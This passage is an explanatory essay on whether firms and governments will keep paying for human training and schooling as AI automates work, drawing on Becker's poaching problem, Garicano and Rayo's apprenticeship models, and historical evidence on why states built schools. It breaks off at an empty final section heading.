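# Will firms and states keep investing in human skills once AI can do the work?

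## What investing in human skills means and who pays for it

Economists use "human capital" to mean skills and knowledge that make a person more productive and that take time or money to acquire. Examples include a nurse's training and a child's ability to read. Like a machine, human capital requires investment now and brings returns later. But it belongs to the person who has it and leaves the firm when that person does, which explains much of the economics of training.

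Firms train workers and states pay for schools partly because skilled people produce more. That reason may weaken as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over more skilled work, though economists disagree about how much. Some expect firms to stop training beginners. Others fear that governments will lose interest in educating citizens whose work they no longer need. Firms and governments may also keep spending, because skilled people could become more valuable when they work with AI. Each prediction depends on who pays for skills now and what they get in return.

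### Who pays, and for what

States pay for most schooling. The OECD's *Key system-level indicators of education finance* reports that, across a group of mostly rich countries, governments spent an average of 12,438 US dollars per student below university level in 2022. Private and foreign sources added 1,088. At universities and other tertiary institutions, governments spent 15,102 dollars per student, research included, and private sources spent 6,343. Public and private spending together came to 4.7% of national income. The Irish Times' *Ireland spends less on education than all OECD countries, new data shows* (2026) reports a newer OECD average of 14,291 dollars per student for secondary education alone.

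Learners and their families pay much of the private share, mostly as tuition fees. The split between public and private spending is rough, because the OECD also counts as private the money from companies and foundations and the fees students pay with government grants or loans. It leaves out living expenses, and education budgets don't include the wages students give up by not working.

Employers pay for continuing training, meaning courses and instruction for their existing staff. *Advanced Digital Technologies and Investment in Employee Training* (Brunello, Rückert and colleagues, 2024) cites European figures for 2016, when 43.7% of adults aged 25 to 64 took part in job-related education and training and employers sponsored 87.9% of it. The 43.7% probably covers learning of every kind, because *Adult education and training*, from the EU's vocational training agency Cedefop, gives nearly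 the same rates for all adult education and training that year, 43.6% for men and 43.8% for women. Those rates rose to 46% and 47.2% in 2022.

The OECD's *Why is participation not more common?* gives newer averages, from a 2023 survey, for job-related learning alone. In the previous twelve months, 40% of adults aged 25 to 65 had taken job-related courses or instruction outside the formal education system. Of these learners, 65% said that their employer had paid at least part of the cost, and 74% of the learning took place in paid hours. The 65% may be too low because, as the OECD points out, people do not always notice what workplace training costs their employer. Paid hours matter as much as fees because the largest single cost of a course is usually the time of the staff who attend it.

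Firms spend little on training per worker. In the survey of firms in Europe and the United States that Brunello and colleagues use, average training spending in 2023 was 260 euros per employee, ranging from 29 euros in Greece to 453 in Belgium. Only 56.3% of firms spent anything, and those that did averaged 461 euros. These averages count all employees, whether or not they were trained, and what new hires learn from colleagues is seldom recorded as spending.

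Apprenticeship, a period of paid work combined with training, divides the cost of training between the firm and the learner. The firm pays a wage and provides the teaching, while the learner accepts low pay and does useful work. In Germany, public rules set the curriculum. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) discusses a 1991 German study that estimated both the firm's costs and the value of the apprentice's work. An apprentice cost the average firm almost 30,000 marks a year in pay, trainers' time and materials. The researchers asked supervisors which jobs apprentices did and how well, then valued that work at skilled workers' wages, which came to about 12,000 marks. The apprentice's work therefore covered about two-fifths of the cost, and the firm paid the rest.

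### General skills, specific skills and the poaching problem

Why firms pay for any investment in human skills is a puzzle that goes back to the American economist Gary Becker's 1964 distinction between general skills, which are useful to many employers, and specific skills, which are useful only to the current one. Running a printing press is a general skill, even though it is of little use outside the printing industry, because many printers would pay for it. Knowing the quirks of one company's in-house software is a specific skill.

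An employer who pays for specific skills runs little risk of losing them to a competitor, who has no use for them. But a firm that pays for general skills may lose the trained worker to a rival that paid nothing. The British economist Arthur Pigou described this poaching problem in 1912, and the remedy that came out of such early work was government subsidy.

Becker started from the same point but reached a different conclusion. He reasoned that in a competitive labour market, rivals bid up a trained worker's wage until it equals the value of what the worker produces. The firm that did the training cannot recover its money, so it will not pay for general skills. But the worker gets the whole benefit, and so has good reason to pay for the training by accepting a wage below the value of their work while they learn. Securities brokers, often with business degrees, do roughly this when they work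 for close to the minimum wage until they qualify. If workers can pay this way, poaching causes no shortage of training, and better loans may be the remedy for workers who cannot afford it.

Two things make it hard for trainees to pay for their training by accepting low wages. Most people cannot live on very little for years or borrow against a future salary. The employer also controls the trainee's time, so it can promise training in return for low pay and then put the trainee on ordinary production. A court would struggle to enforce the promise, because much of what the firm owes is advice, practice and mentoring that nobody can specify in advance.

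Becker's theory also predicts, wrongly, that firms never pay for general skills. German apprentices follow a set curriculum and sit an outside exam, so what they learn is largely general. The average firm in the 1991 study lost about 18,000 marks a year per apprentice counting all its trainers' hours, or about 6,000 excluding part-time trainers, whom it would employ anyway. Acemoglu and Pischke then assumed that skilled workers produce twice what they earn, which works against their case by doubling the value of an apprentice's output. On that assumption, and still excluding part-time trainers, the average firm makes money on apprentices, but firms with more than 500 employees still lose about 7,500 marks a year on each.

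American temporary-work agencies are a clearer example of firms paying for skills that workers can use anywhere. They have taught typing and computing to people who had no obligation to them afterwards. The agencies paid all the monetary costs, though the trainees were unpaid during the course.

Acemoglu and Pischke's explanation is that firms pay for general skills when training raises wages by less than it raises productivity. Let *f* be what a worker with a given amount of training produces, *w* the wage and *c* the cost of the training. In Becker's market *w* equals *f* at every level of training, and the firm gains nothing from having better-trained staff. Suppose instead that *w* lies below *f* and climbs more slowly. Then the firm's margin, *f* minus *w*, widens with each additional bit of training, and the firm will go on paying until one more unit of training costs as much as it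 adds to the margin:

*c*′ = *f*′ − *w*′

The marks denote the change from one more unit of training. A fixed margin per worker gives the firm no reason to train. If it keeps 1,000 euros a year on every worker, trained or not, it profits from employing people but earns nothing more by teaching them.

Wages can rise less than output after training for several reasons. Changing jobs is costly for workers and replacing them is costly for firms, so the two sides bargain and split the gain. Outside employers often cannot see how much training someone has had, or how able they are, and bid less than the person is worth. Ignorance about training explains less in Germany, where exams certify it. A minimum wage can also make wages lag, because when a worker's output is below the legal minimum, training can raise output for a while without raising pay. General skills may also be worth more in combination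 with specific ones, as when someone who knows a piece of software also knows what their division needs from it. In all these cases, a skill that any employer could use is partly like one that only the current employer can use.

### When training pays for the firm

These pieces fit into one rule. Ignoring interest, a firm gains by training someone if

(productivity gain − wage gain) × expected years of stay + value of work done during training > cost of training

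Both gains are per year, and the cost includes the trainee's pay. Poaching lowers the firm's return because rivals' offers shorten the trainee's stay and push up the wage. In Becker's competitive market the bracket is zero, so the firm trains only if the trainee's work covers the whole cost. This is always possible if the trainee accepts low enough pay.

In an invented example, training raises a worker's output by €4,000 a year and their wage by €2,500. The worker stays for five years, so the firm keeps €7,500. The training costs €20,000, but the trainee's work is worth €15,000, so the firm comes out €2,500 ahead. AI can change more than one of these figures.

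| Case | Productivity gain | Wage gain | Firm keeps over 5 years | Trainee's work | Cost | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 20,000 | +2,500 |
| AI does part of the trainee's work | 4,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 | 20,000 | −2,500 |
| AI also makes trained people more productive | 6,000 | 3,500 | 12,500 | 10,000 | 20,000 | +2,500 |
| The same, but wages take the whole increase | 6,000 | 4,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 | 20,000 | −2,500 |

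The argument that firms will stop training beginners rests mainly on the change from the first row to the second, because beginners have long done routine work in return for training. The third row gives the hopeful reply, that AI could make skilled people more valuable. The fourth row shows that this reply works only if the firm keeps some of the extra value. If firms compete so hard for experts that the experts get all of it, the firm still loses, although the experts do very well.

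The rule multiplies by the number of years the worker stays, but the firm stops earning a return on a skill once a machine matches it, even if the worker has not left. If that happens after three years instead of five, the firm in the first row keeps 4,500, and its surplus of 2,500 becomes a loss of 500. A firm that expects rapid progress in AI might decide against training for this reason alone, well before AI can do the job.

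Learners and states weigh investment in skills differently. A learner can compare the fees and lost pay with the wage gain over a whole career, whoever the employer is. A government recovers some of its spending through taxes and also has aims that do not depend on output, such as equal opportunity.

### Substitutes, complements and what spending measures

A technology is a substitute for a skill if it lowers the value of having that skill, and a complement if it raises that value. Brunello and colleagues use a stricter definition that economists can test with data from firms, under which technology and training are substitutes if more of the technology reduces what an additional unit of training adds to output. Suppose a machine alone adds 10 to a firm's output, training alone adds 6, and the two together add 13. They are substitutes because training adds only 3 once the firm has the machine,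 but the firm still produces more with both than with either alone.

The same AI system can substitute for one person's skills and complement another's. The economist Luis Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, gives examples from law and programming. AI can draft a standard employment contract, which makes that drafting skill less valuable. But someone who recognises when an unusual business structure needs its own wording, or when AI-written code has a security hole, can now do far more work. Garicano calls the dividing line the supervision threshold, the skill level above which people use AI as a tool instead of competing with it. A related term is oversight capacity, the supply of people able to judge an AI system's work, notice its failures and take over or stop it. This depends largely on general skills, so the poaching problem applies here too.

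The value of training also depends on how much of a job AI can do. Under partial substitution, AI does some of an occupation's tasks, and training for the rest may become more or less valuable. Under full substitution, AI does all of them more cheaply than a trained person. The training rule then implies that a firm would not train, because it gains nothing from teaching someone to do what it can buy for less, and the trainee's practice work is worth no more than the price of having AI do it. Past automation has mostly been partial substitution, so evidence from it cannot settle what would happen under full substitution.

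Finally, spending on skills and the skills themselves don't always change together. Spending is the price of a unit of training multiplied by the number of units, as Brunello and colleagues note, and digital courses are generally cheaper than classrooms. In the second row of the table, AI has cut the value of the trainee's work and the firm has stopped training. If an AI tutor brought the cost down from 20,000 to 15,000, the firm would again come out ahead, by 2,500, and would resume training. It would be spending a quarter less than before for the same skill, so someone looking only at its accounts would see a cut.

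Public budgets can mislead in a similar way. According to the OECD, government spending on education rose by 13.1% on average after inflation between 2015 and 2022, while its share of all government spending fell from about 11% to about 10%. States therefore invested more by the first measure and less by the second, and neither measures what students learned.

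## The case that firms will stop training beginners

The case that firms will stop training beginners rests on AI taking over the routine work that helps pay for their training. In Silicon Continent, Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. Billing 2,000 hours a year brings in $800,000 to $1.2 million, which covers the associate's salary and helps pay for the training. Once AI reviews the contracts, the firm cannot bill those hours. Garicano calls this the "AI-Becker problem". Garicano argues that firms have accepted the risk of poaching because juniors brought in enough money to cover their costs before they left.

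The economist Luis Rayo, who has worked out the mathematics with Garicano, sees apprentices as trading routine work for knowledge. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), he explains that AI now does such work almost for free, so "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

For centuries, beginners have worked in exchange for training. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2017) quotes Adam Smith's remark that apprentices who could not give the master money gave time. It also cites a 1992 study of American surgical residents, who averaged 98 hours a week in the hospital and spent about 20 of them on menial tasks, such as inserting drips and pushing wheelchairs. These tasks taught them little but were useful to the hospital.

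### Why firms teach slowly

A beginner without the savings to buy the knowledge could promise to pay for it later, but could break that promise once trained. In Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Trainees Get Stuck with So Much Grunt Work?* (2018), Rayo imagines a sushi chef whose protégé learns everything, opens a restaurant and never pays. The chef can prevent this only by holding back some knowledge, so that the protégé always has a reason to stay.

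*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) works out how much training a firm should hold back to maximize its profit, and for how long. In the model, the skills are general, so a trainee who leaves earns the full value of what they know. Teaching costs nothing and takes no time, so any delay is deliberate. The firm and the trainee discount the future at the same interest rate, *r*. Garicano and Rayo prove that the firm does best by keeping everything the trainee produces until training ends. Trainees need something to live on, but Fudenberg and Rayo show that the mathematics barely changes if "output" means output above a basic wage.

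Suppose a fully trained worker produces 300,000 a year and the interest rate is 10%. If the firm teaches everything on the first day, the trainee leaves and the firm earns nothing. If it instead gives two lessons a year apart, the trainee will hand over the whole first year's output for the second lesson only if there is enough left to learn. The first lesson can therefore raise output to at most 300,000 ÷ 1.1, or about 273,000, which the firm keeps as profit. With three lessons over two years, the trainee's output starts lower, at about 248,000, but the firm collects for two years and earns about 496,000 in present value. Each extra year adds a payment but reduces the present value of every payment.

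The general result follows the same reasoning. Let *X* be a graduate's yearly output, *T* the length of training in years and *y*(*t*) the trainee's output at time *t*. A trainee who leaves at time *t* earns *y*(*t*) a year from then on, which is worth *y*(*t*)/*r*. A trainee who stays earns nothing until *T* and then *X* a year, which is worth *e*^(−*r*(*T*−*t*)) × *X*/*r* at time *t*. Trainees stay if staying is worth at least as much as leaving. Because the firm keeps the output, it teaches as fast as this condition allows, and the two values are equal throughout:

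*y*(*t*) = *X* × *e*^(−*r*(*T*−*t*))

The trainee's saleable knowledge grows at the interest rate, because if it grew more slowly, the trainee would do better to leave and start earning from it.

To find the firm's profit, discount each moment's output back to the first day. Output grows at *r* and discounting shrinks it at *r*, so every moment of training is worth the same amount, *X* × *e*^(−*rT*). Over the whole period this gives

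profit = *T* × *e*^(−*rT*) × *X*

Profit rises with *T* at first, because the firm collects for longer, and then falls, because the trainee has to start with less knowledge. The slope is *X* × *e*^(−*rT*) × (1 − *rT*), which reaches zero at *T* = 1/*r*. The trainee's starting output is then *X*/*e*, where *e* is Euler's number, about 2.718. Garicano and Rayo (2017) call this the "1/e rule" in the published version, *Relational knowledge transfers*. The firm teaches the beginner, free of charge, enough to produce about 37% of a graduate's output, and the beginner earns the remaining knowledge by working.

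If *r* is 10% and *X* is 300,000, training lasts ten years, the trainee starts at about 110,000 a year, and the firm's profit is about 1.10 million.

The model explains why training is slow better than it explains how long it lasts. At an interest rate of 5%, it predicts twenty years of training, which is longer than almost any real apprenticeship. Fudenberg and Rayo get shorter periods by letting the firm also demand excessive hours of skilled work, so that the worker compensates the firm faster.

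### What AI does to the bargain

Now suppose that AI lets anyone produce a yearly output of *a* without training. A firm can no longer charge for teaching people to reach that level. If *a* is below *X*/*e*, this costs the firm nothing, because it was giving that knowledge away on the first day. If *a* is above *X*/*e*, training has to start at *a*, because beginners would do better alone with AI than in a longer apprenticeship that started them lower. Output still grows at *r* until it reaches *X*, so

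*T* = ln(*X*/*a*) / *r*

This matches a case in the 2013 paper where the beginner is productive before the first lesson. The firm's profit is then *a* × *T*.

| Case | Output with AI and no training (*a*) | Graduate's output (*X*) | *X*/*a* | Years of training | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | 300,000 | – | 10.0 | 1.10 million |
| AI does some junior work | 150,000 | 300,000 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 1.04 million |
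| AI comes close to the expert | 250,000 | 300,000 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.46 million |
| AI does some junior work and helps experts | 150,000 | 450,000 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 1.66 million |
| AI does more junior work and helps experts less | 200,000 | 400,000 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 1.39 million |

In the fourth row, the hopeful case, AI raises a graduate's output to 450,000, and training goes back to ten years because the gap between AI's level and the expert's is wide again. Rayo describes this as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling.

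In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) define the expertise leverage ratio, *X*/*a*, as a fully trained person's output divided by that of a beginner who just outperforms AI. Their central result is that a career path is "guaranteed viable" when this ratio is above *e*, meaning that training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. This is because a ratio above *e* puts AI's level below the one at which the firm would have started the trainee even without AI.

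Training can continue when the ratio is below *e*. The ratio is 2 in both the second and last rows, but the firm loses only about 6% of its profit in the second and earns more than it did before AI in the last. A ratio above *e* does not help a firm that was already losing money on beginners. The guarantee also requires that AI has not lowered *X*, because the firm's profit above the threshold is *X*/(*er*).

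The formula leaves out the cost of recruiting beginners and settling them in. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) points out that training happens in the 2025 model only if the pair gains more from it than this onboarding cost. If the cost were 500,000, the firm would train beginners in the second row of the table but not in the third. As AI improved, the firm might see its profit shrink only slightly for years and then stop hiring trainees altogether.

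The calculation is probably too optimistic, partly because it counts everything the trainee produces as a gain to the firm. This makes sense if AI needs a person to run it. If AI could produce the first 150,000 by itself, the firm would gain only what the trainee added, and the 6.9 years of training in the second row would be worth about 0.29 million instead of 1.04 million. A ratio above *e* would then no longer be enough.

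Second, AI keeps improving while people train. In the fourth row, a trainee produces about 273,000 a year at the halfway point. If AI has reached 300,000 by then, the trainee is behind it again, and the firm has five more years of teaching to do. The future value of *X* is uncertain too. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* attributes much of AI's present productivity gain to people who built their judgement before AI existed. Someone who learned with AI from the start might not reach the same output.

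### Learning from weaker teachers

Garicano and Rayo study one teacher and one trainee. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) studies many beginners competing for good teachers and finds that automation can cause harm even if every beginner still has a job.

Ide studies tacit knowledge, practical skill that nobody can fully write down and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. A junior banker can learn from a manual how to fill in a financial model. But choosing the right model, or noticing that a figure looks wrong, takes judgement that the junior learns from a senior colleague.

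People in Ide's model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert runs a project made up of routine tasks, some done by machines and the rest by novices. Novices become exactly as skilled as the expert they work for. Each active expert employs *n* novices, where *n* is greater than 1, and the weakest experts employ none. The economy grows because the best experts pass their skills to several people in each generation, while the weakest pass on nothing. Output eventually grows by a factor of *n*^*θ* per generation, where *θ* is between 0 and 1 and is higher when exceptional experts are more common.

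Novices would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no wealth, and they cannot borrow against a skill because a lender cannot seize it if they default. They can offer only their labour, and the wage cannot fall below zero. The best experts therefore have more applicants than places. Ide points to McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group, which accept about 0.6% and 1% of applicants. This is weak evidence because, as Ide acknowledges, such firms also select for ability.

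When machines take over more of the routine tasks in Ide's illustrative example, each expert who employs novices has 1.2 of them instead of 1.7. Output immediately rises by 68%, partly because the machines are better at the tasks and partly because the novices whom top experts no longer need go to experts who had none. The share of experts with novices rises from 59% to 83%, and everyone still has work.

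But the newly active teachers are the least skilled, and their novices become weaker teachers. Long-run growth drops from about 30% per generation to about 10%. After three generations, output is slightly below what it would have been without the new machines, and after four it is 16% below.

Top experts have no reason to prevent this. They gain the extra output from automation now, and they cannot charge novices for the training places they withdraw. Ide proves that automation lowers total welfare if people give enough weight to the future, even though it raises output immediately.

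The size of these effects is little guide to real economies, because Ide chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism. The early data on junior hiring do not show which employers the displaced juniors went to, and Ide relies on evidence from other settings. For example, the economist Paul Oyer found in 2006 that people who finish economics doctorates when universities are hiring few people start at lower-ranked institutions and have weaker research records years later. That supports the idea that a first job shapes skills, but it does not show that AI is moving anyone to worse teachers.

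Automation can also increase the number of novices who get trained. If AI cuts the time an expert spends supervising each project, the expert can run more projects. Suppose a project used to need 17 novices and now needs 12. An expert who can run two projects instead of one takes on 24 novices, so more people learn from the best experts. The number of novices rises as long as each expert can run more than about 1.4 projects.

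Whether experts get that far depends on what takes up their time. If they spend most of it overseeing novices, faster AI frees little of it. Ide thinks early data on junior hiring fit displacement better than expansion, and suggests that AI may so far be saving experts only a little time. That explanation weakens as AI improves, but experts' attention would still be limited.

New technology can also create junior work. Spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic, but they also created work for junior analysts, who clean data and check formulas. In Ide's model, technology that creates enough valuable junior work raises output and growth, because top experts hire more novices to do it.

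### Promotion and hiring freezes

In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, people learn by doing routine work, at a rate that depends on how many tasks firms leave to them, and become managers once they are skilled enough. Managers use AI to create new products and new tasks. Cheap AI therefore takes work away from juniors but also, through the managers, gives them new work to learn from.

If people learn enough from doing the work, an economy can settle into either of two states with the same technology. In the first, firms automate little, juniors learn quickly, and the many skilled managers keep inventing new tasks. In the second, firms automate most or all junior work and few people learn anything. Cheaper AI improves the first state further but pushes learning towards zero in the second, an outcome Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap".

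Low junior pay helps sustain the good state because it gives firms less reason to automate. But a single trainee cannot change a firm's decision by accepting lower pay, and a firm that keeps its junior tasks alone mostly trains workers for the rest of the industry. Workers bear nearly all the loss from the trap. Firms' profits are about the same in both states, so a firm could not tell from its accounts that it was in the trap.

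Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, are more hopeful about the long run. In their model, firms have a fixed number of tasks, which they can give to juniors or to more productive seniors. Each year some juniors become seniors, and some workers at both levels leave. If AI suddenly makes seniors much more productive, they can do most of the work, and firms freeze junior hiring. But seniors keep leaving, and a few years later there are too few of them. Firms then hire a large group of juniors, who later become a surplus of seniors, and a smaller freeze may follow.

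The swings die out, and the firm ends up with the same number of juniors per senior as before:

juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave ÷ (share of juniors who stay × share of juniors who qualify)

If 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave each year, and 5% of juniors qualify as seniors, firms need 2.5 juniors for every senior. A one-off gain in productivity cannot change this ratio because productivity is not in the formula, but faster learning can. If AI raised the share of juniors who qualify each year to 15%, firms would permanently need only about 0.8 juniors per senior, although the supply of seniors would still be secure.

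Even a temporary freeze is serious for the people it catches, whom Friebel and colleagues call a "lost cohort". They have fewer chances to work and learn, while people who start a few years later benefit from the shortage of senior workers.

In Friebel and colleagues' basic model, the poaching problem means that a firm can stop training juniors without reducing its own later supply of seniors, because it can always hire them from outside. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, has called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", because nobody would have learned anything ten years later. His argument gives a firm a reason to keep training for its own future where skills are specific to the firm, because it then has to promote its own people and loses value when it runs out of them.

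The recovery after a hiring freeze also depends on AI replacing only part of what juniors do. In the model, juniors remain worth hiring, and AI only changes how much they and their seniors can do. If AI did junior tasks almost free, as Garicano and Rayo assume for lower-level work, firms short of seniors would have less reason to start hiring juniors again.

### What these arguments assume about learning

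Garicano and Rayo assume that beginners have no money, and so does Ide. Giving them money would clearly help in Ide's model, where novices would pay to keep their places with the best experts. In Garicano and Rayo's model, trainees with savings get a bigger first lesson and finish sooner.

How much it would help to let beginners pay for training, for example through contracts to repay the firm later, depends on how good AI is. A firm can sell the difference between a graduate's output and what anyone can do with AI, which is worth (*X* − *a*)/*r* in today's money. In the table's first row this is 3 million, and the firm collects 1.10 million of it through the trainee's labour. With *a* at 150,000 it is 1.5 million, and the firm collects 1.04 million. With *a* at 250,000 it is only 0.5 million, and the firm already collects 0.46 million, so letting beginners pay could add very little.

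If training stopped there, it would be mainly because the firm had little left to teach that AI could not already do, rather than because of poverty. The firm and the trainee would lose little. Everyone else could lose more, because a trained person later trains others, and Garicano and Rayo's formula counts only the gain to one firm and one trainee.

A second assumption is that people learn these skills only at work. Ide cites a study by Natalia Emanuel and colleagues, who compared engineers at a large American company using office closures and later return-to-office orders. Younger engineers who sat with experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, and other firms were more likely to hire them away. So some skill seems to pass between people who work together, and some of it is general enough for rivals to pay for.

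But some junior work teaches almost nothing. If AI took over only the surgical residents' 20 hours of menial tasks, they would learn almost as much but have less work to offer in exchange for training. Ide finds that automating such tasks does not reduce how much skill experts pass on, and may increase it by freeing their time. In Garicano and Rayo's account, the same change could make residents unprofitable to train. The accounts differ because Ide's experts need novices to get the remaining work done, whereas Garicano and Rayo's firm takes on novices only to profit from training them.

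Rayo suggests that universities could bring students above AI's level before firms hire them. This would spare firms the early, unprofitable part of training, which helps if that part is expensive. In the formula, though, teaching costs nothing, and students who arrive knowing more leave the firm with less to sell. Better schooling could therefore raise people's skills while shortening the training that firms give.

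The assumption most vulnerable to progress in AI is that people cannot write down tacit knowledge and machines cannot teach it. AI systems learn from examples, much as an apprentice does, and can apply what they learn in many places at once. Ide allows that AI may help novices learn by giving them many examples and guidance on demand, or may make some of today's expertise obsolete. Even then, Ide expects people to need judgement to tell when AI's output is reliable.

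The evidence that AI teaches well is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-support agents solved problems at a 15% higher rate with AI assistants, and Friebel and colleagues cite this as a sign that novices can gain experience faster. They also cite an education study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in which students with unrestricted access to AI did better while they had it but worse in exams after losing it. According to Afrouzi and colleagues, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned people to use AI and found that using it reduced the skills they acquired.

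If AI becomes a good teacher, it has the same effect in Garicano and Rayo's formula as a rise in *a*. The firm has less knowledge to sell, so it trains people for fewer years or not at all. They can still become just as skilled, because they learn from AI what the firm used to teach.

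## The case that states will stop paying for education

Poaching is less of a risk for a state than for a firm, because most of the people a state educates stay in the country and pay taxes there for decades, whichever employer they choose. But AI could end this return on education spending even if nobody leaves.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, use that phrase for the claim that governments and companies that earn from AI instead of people will lose their incentive to invest in people. For schooling, the argument has four steps:

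1. States invest in people because people give them taxes, economic growth and soldiers.
2. Labour-replacing AI would give states revenue, growth and military strength without needing those people.
3. The state's return on educating a citizen would therefore fall towards zero.
4. Governments would then cut education, partly because a state that kept spending without a return could fall behind its rivals.

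Drago and Laine define labour-replacing AI as AI that does the vast majority of today's paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, so that human work has almost no market value. They assume that it will need enormous amounts of capital and that a few companies and states will control it. They expect progress to accelerate gradually, robots to arrive later than AI that does office work, and several powers to compete without one pulling far ahead.

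In this argument, governments would have no economic reason to fund schools even if parents always wanted human teachers. Competition between AI companies could pass much of the gain on to their customers, but it would not restore the return on schooling, because it would not make a school-leaver's work worth more.

### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, echoes in its title the resource curse, the claim that countries living on oil or minerals tend to do worse, in part because they neglect their people. A ruler can hire foreign contractors to extract the oil and use the proceeds to pay security forces, so the local population's work hardly matters. Drago and Laine argue that rulers of such states invest just enough to get the oil out of the ground and to the ports. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals,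 yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The computer scientist Andrew Ng also compares AI to resource wealth in a letter, *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*.

Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken governments' incentive to pay for education more than oil does. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries. Oil states also need people to staff the army and the civil service, and AI could eventually do that work too.

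Drago and Laine's own examples show that resource income does not by itself determine how rulers treat people. They quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014, and each had one autocrat in power from the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on the public when they fear losing power. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear.

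In an oil state, an educated citizen can still earn more and pay more tax. Rulers who neglect schools can do without that money, and they may not want the political changes that educated people bring. AI that replaces labour would remove those extra earnings, so governments would have less reason to educate people than they do in oil states.

This difference weakens the warning sign that Drago and Laine propose, the share of state revenue that comes from AI companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. But Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil, and the two countries treat their people very differently. A government could also collect half its revenue from AI companies and still gain from every engineer it educated. How much education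 raises people's earnings is a better guide to a government's incentive to pay for it.

### Why states built schools

Some economic history supports the claim that states educate people because they need them. Galor and Moav (2006) argue in *Das Human-Kapital* that factory owners came to favour public schooling because their machines were more profitable when workers were more skilled. The owners could not leave schooling to families because poor parents could not borrow to pay for it.

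In their model, output depends on physical capital *K*, such as machines, and on the total skill of the workforce *H*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *H*^(1−*α*)

Here *A* is the level of technology and *α* is capital's share of income. Let *k* be the amount of capital per unit of skill, and let *γ* be the skill that the first unit of school spending creates. One more unit of money spent on machines adds *αAk*^(*α*−1) to output. The first unit spent on schools adds *γ*(1−*α*)*Ak*^*α*. Schools are the better investment once

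*k* > *α* / ((1 − *α*) × *γ*)

If *α* is one-third and *γ* is 0.25, the threshold for *k* is 2. When *k* is 1, the first unit of school spending adds half as much as another machine, and nobody wants a school tax. When *k* is 4, it adds twice as much, and even the owners who pay most of the tax support it.

Owners and workers agree in this model because each group receives a fixed share of output, so both gain most from whatever raises output most. Galor and Moav note that the agreement breaks down if capital replaces skill more easily than the formula allows. Workers then want higher school taxes than owners do. In the extreme case, machines can do everything that skilled people do, and output is *aK* + *bH*. Each machine then adds *a*, however skilled the workforce is, so its owner gains nothing from other people's schooling. This is Drago and Laine's prediction, expressed in Galor and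 Moav's model.

The English record fits the model fairly well. In 1841 only 4.9% of male workers had jobs that strictly required literacy, and the state spent very little on schools. Manufacturers became alarmed when Britain dominated only 10 of the 90 classes at the Paris Exhibition of 1867. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, described the poaching problem to a parliamentary committee, saying that manufacturers who founded schools would be doing it "in order that others may reap the benefit". The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary schools rose from 11% in 1855 to 74% in 1900. When Parliament voted in 1902 on a law that created state secondary schools, members from counties with more skill-intensive industry were more likely to support it.

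The theory explains the growth of mass schooling better than its origins. Prussia, France, Sweden and the Netherlands began building public education well before they industrialised, for reasons that included religion, social control and military efficiency.

Some owners had the opposite interest. Galor, Moav and Vollrath (2008) argue in *Inequality in Land Ownership, the Emergence of Human Capital Promoting Institutions* that large landowners resisted public schooling because it did little for farm output and drew workers to factories. In the early twentieth-century United States, more concentrated land ownership went with lower education spending. Owners of labour-replacing AI would also gain little from skilled workers, but they would have less reason to resist schooling because they would have no workers to lose and would object only to the taxes.

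Military competition gave states another reason to educate. In *Education and Military Rivalry* (2014), Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues argue that governments threatened by other states want a population that is literate, united and willing to fight. In France, plans for sweeping school reform failed in the 1860s. Support for reform grew after Prussia defeated France in 1870, and primary school became free in 1881 and compulsory in 1882. Japan introduced compulsory schooling in 1872 under pressure from Western powers, and primary enrolment rose from 28.1% of children in 1873 to 98.1% in 1910.

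Aghion and colleagues also studied European countries over 150 years and a wider group of countries since the Second World War. Primary enrolment was higher when a country had a military rival or had recently fought a war. Schooling might itself provoke rivalry, so they also looked at rivalries between a country's neighbours and third countries, which its own schools are unlikely to cause. The result held, and they took this as a sign that the link was causal. In the abstract of the journal version, *Education and military rivalry* (2019), they describe the link more cautiously, as an association.

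AI could weaken this reason too, if drones and automated systems replace mass armies. Drago and Laine compare bronze, which was so scarce that a small warrior elite could dominate the battlefield, with iron, which was plentiful enough to arm large parts of the population and spread power. If weapons come to depend on costly AI, rivalry between states might continue without giving governments a reason to teach everyone to read.

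### Institutions that depend on people

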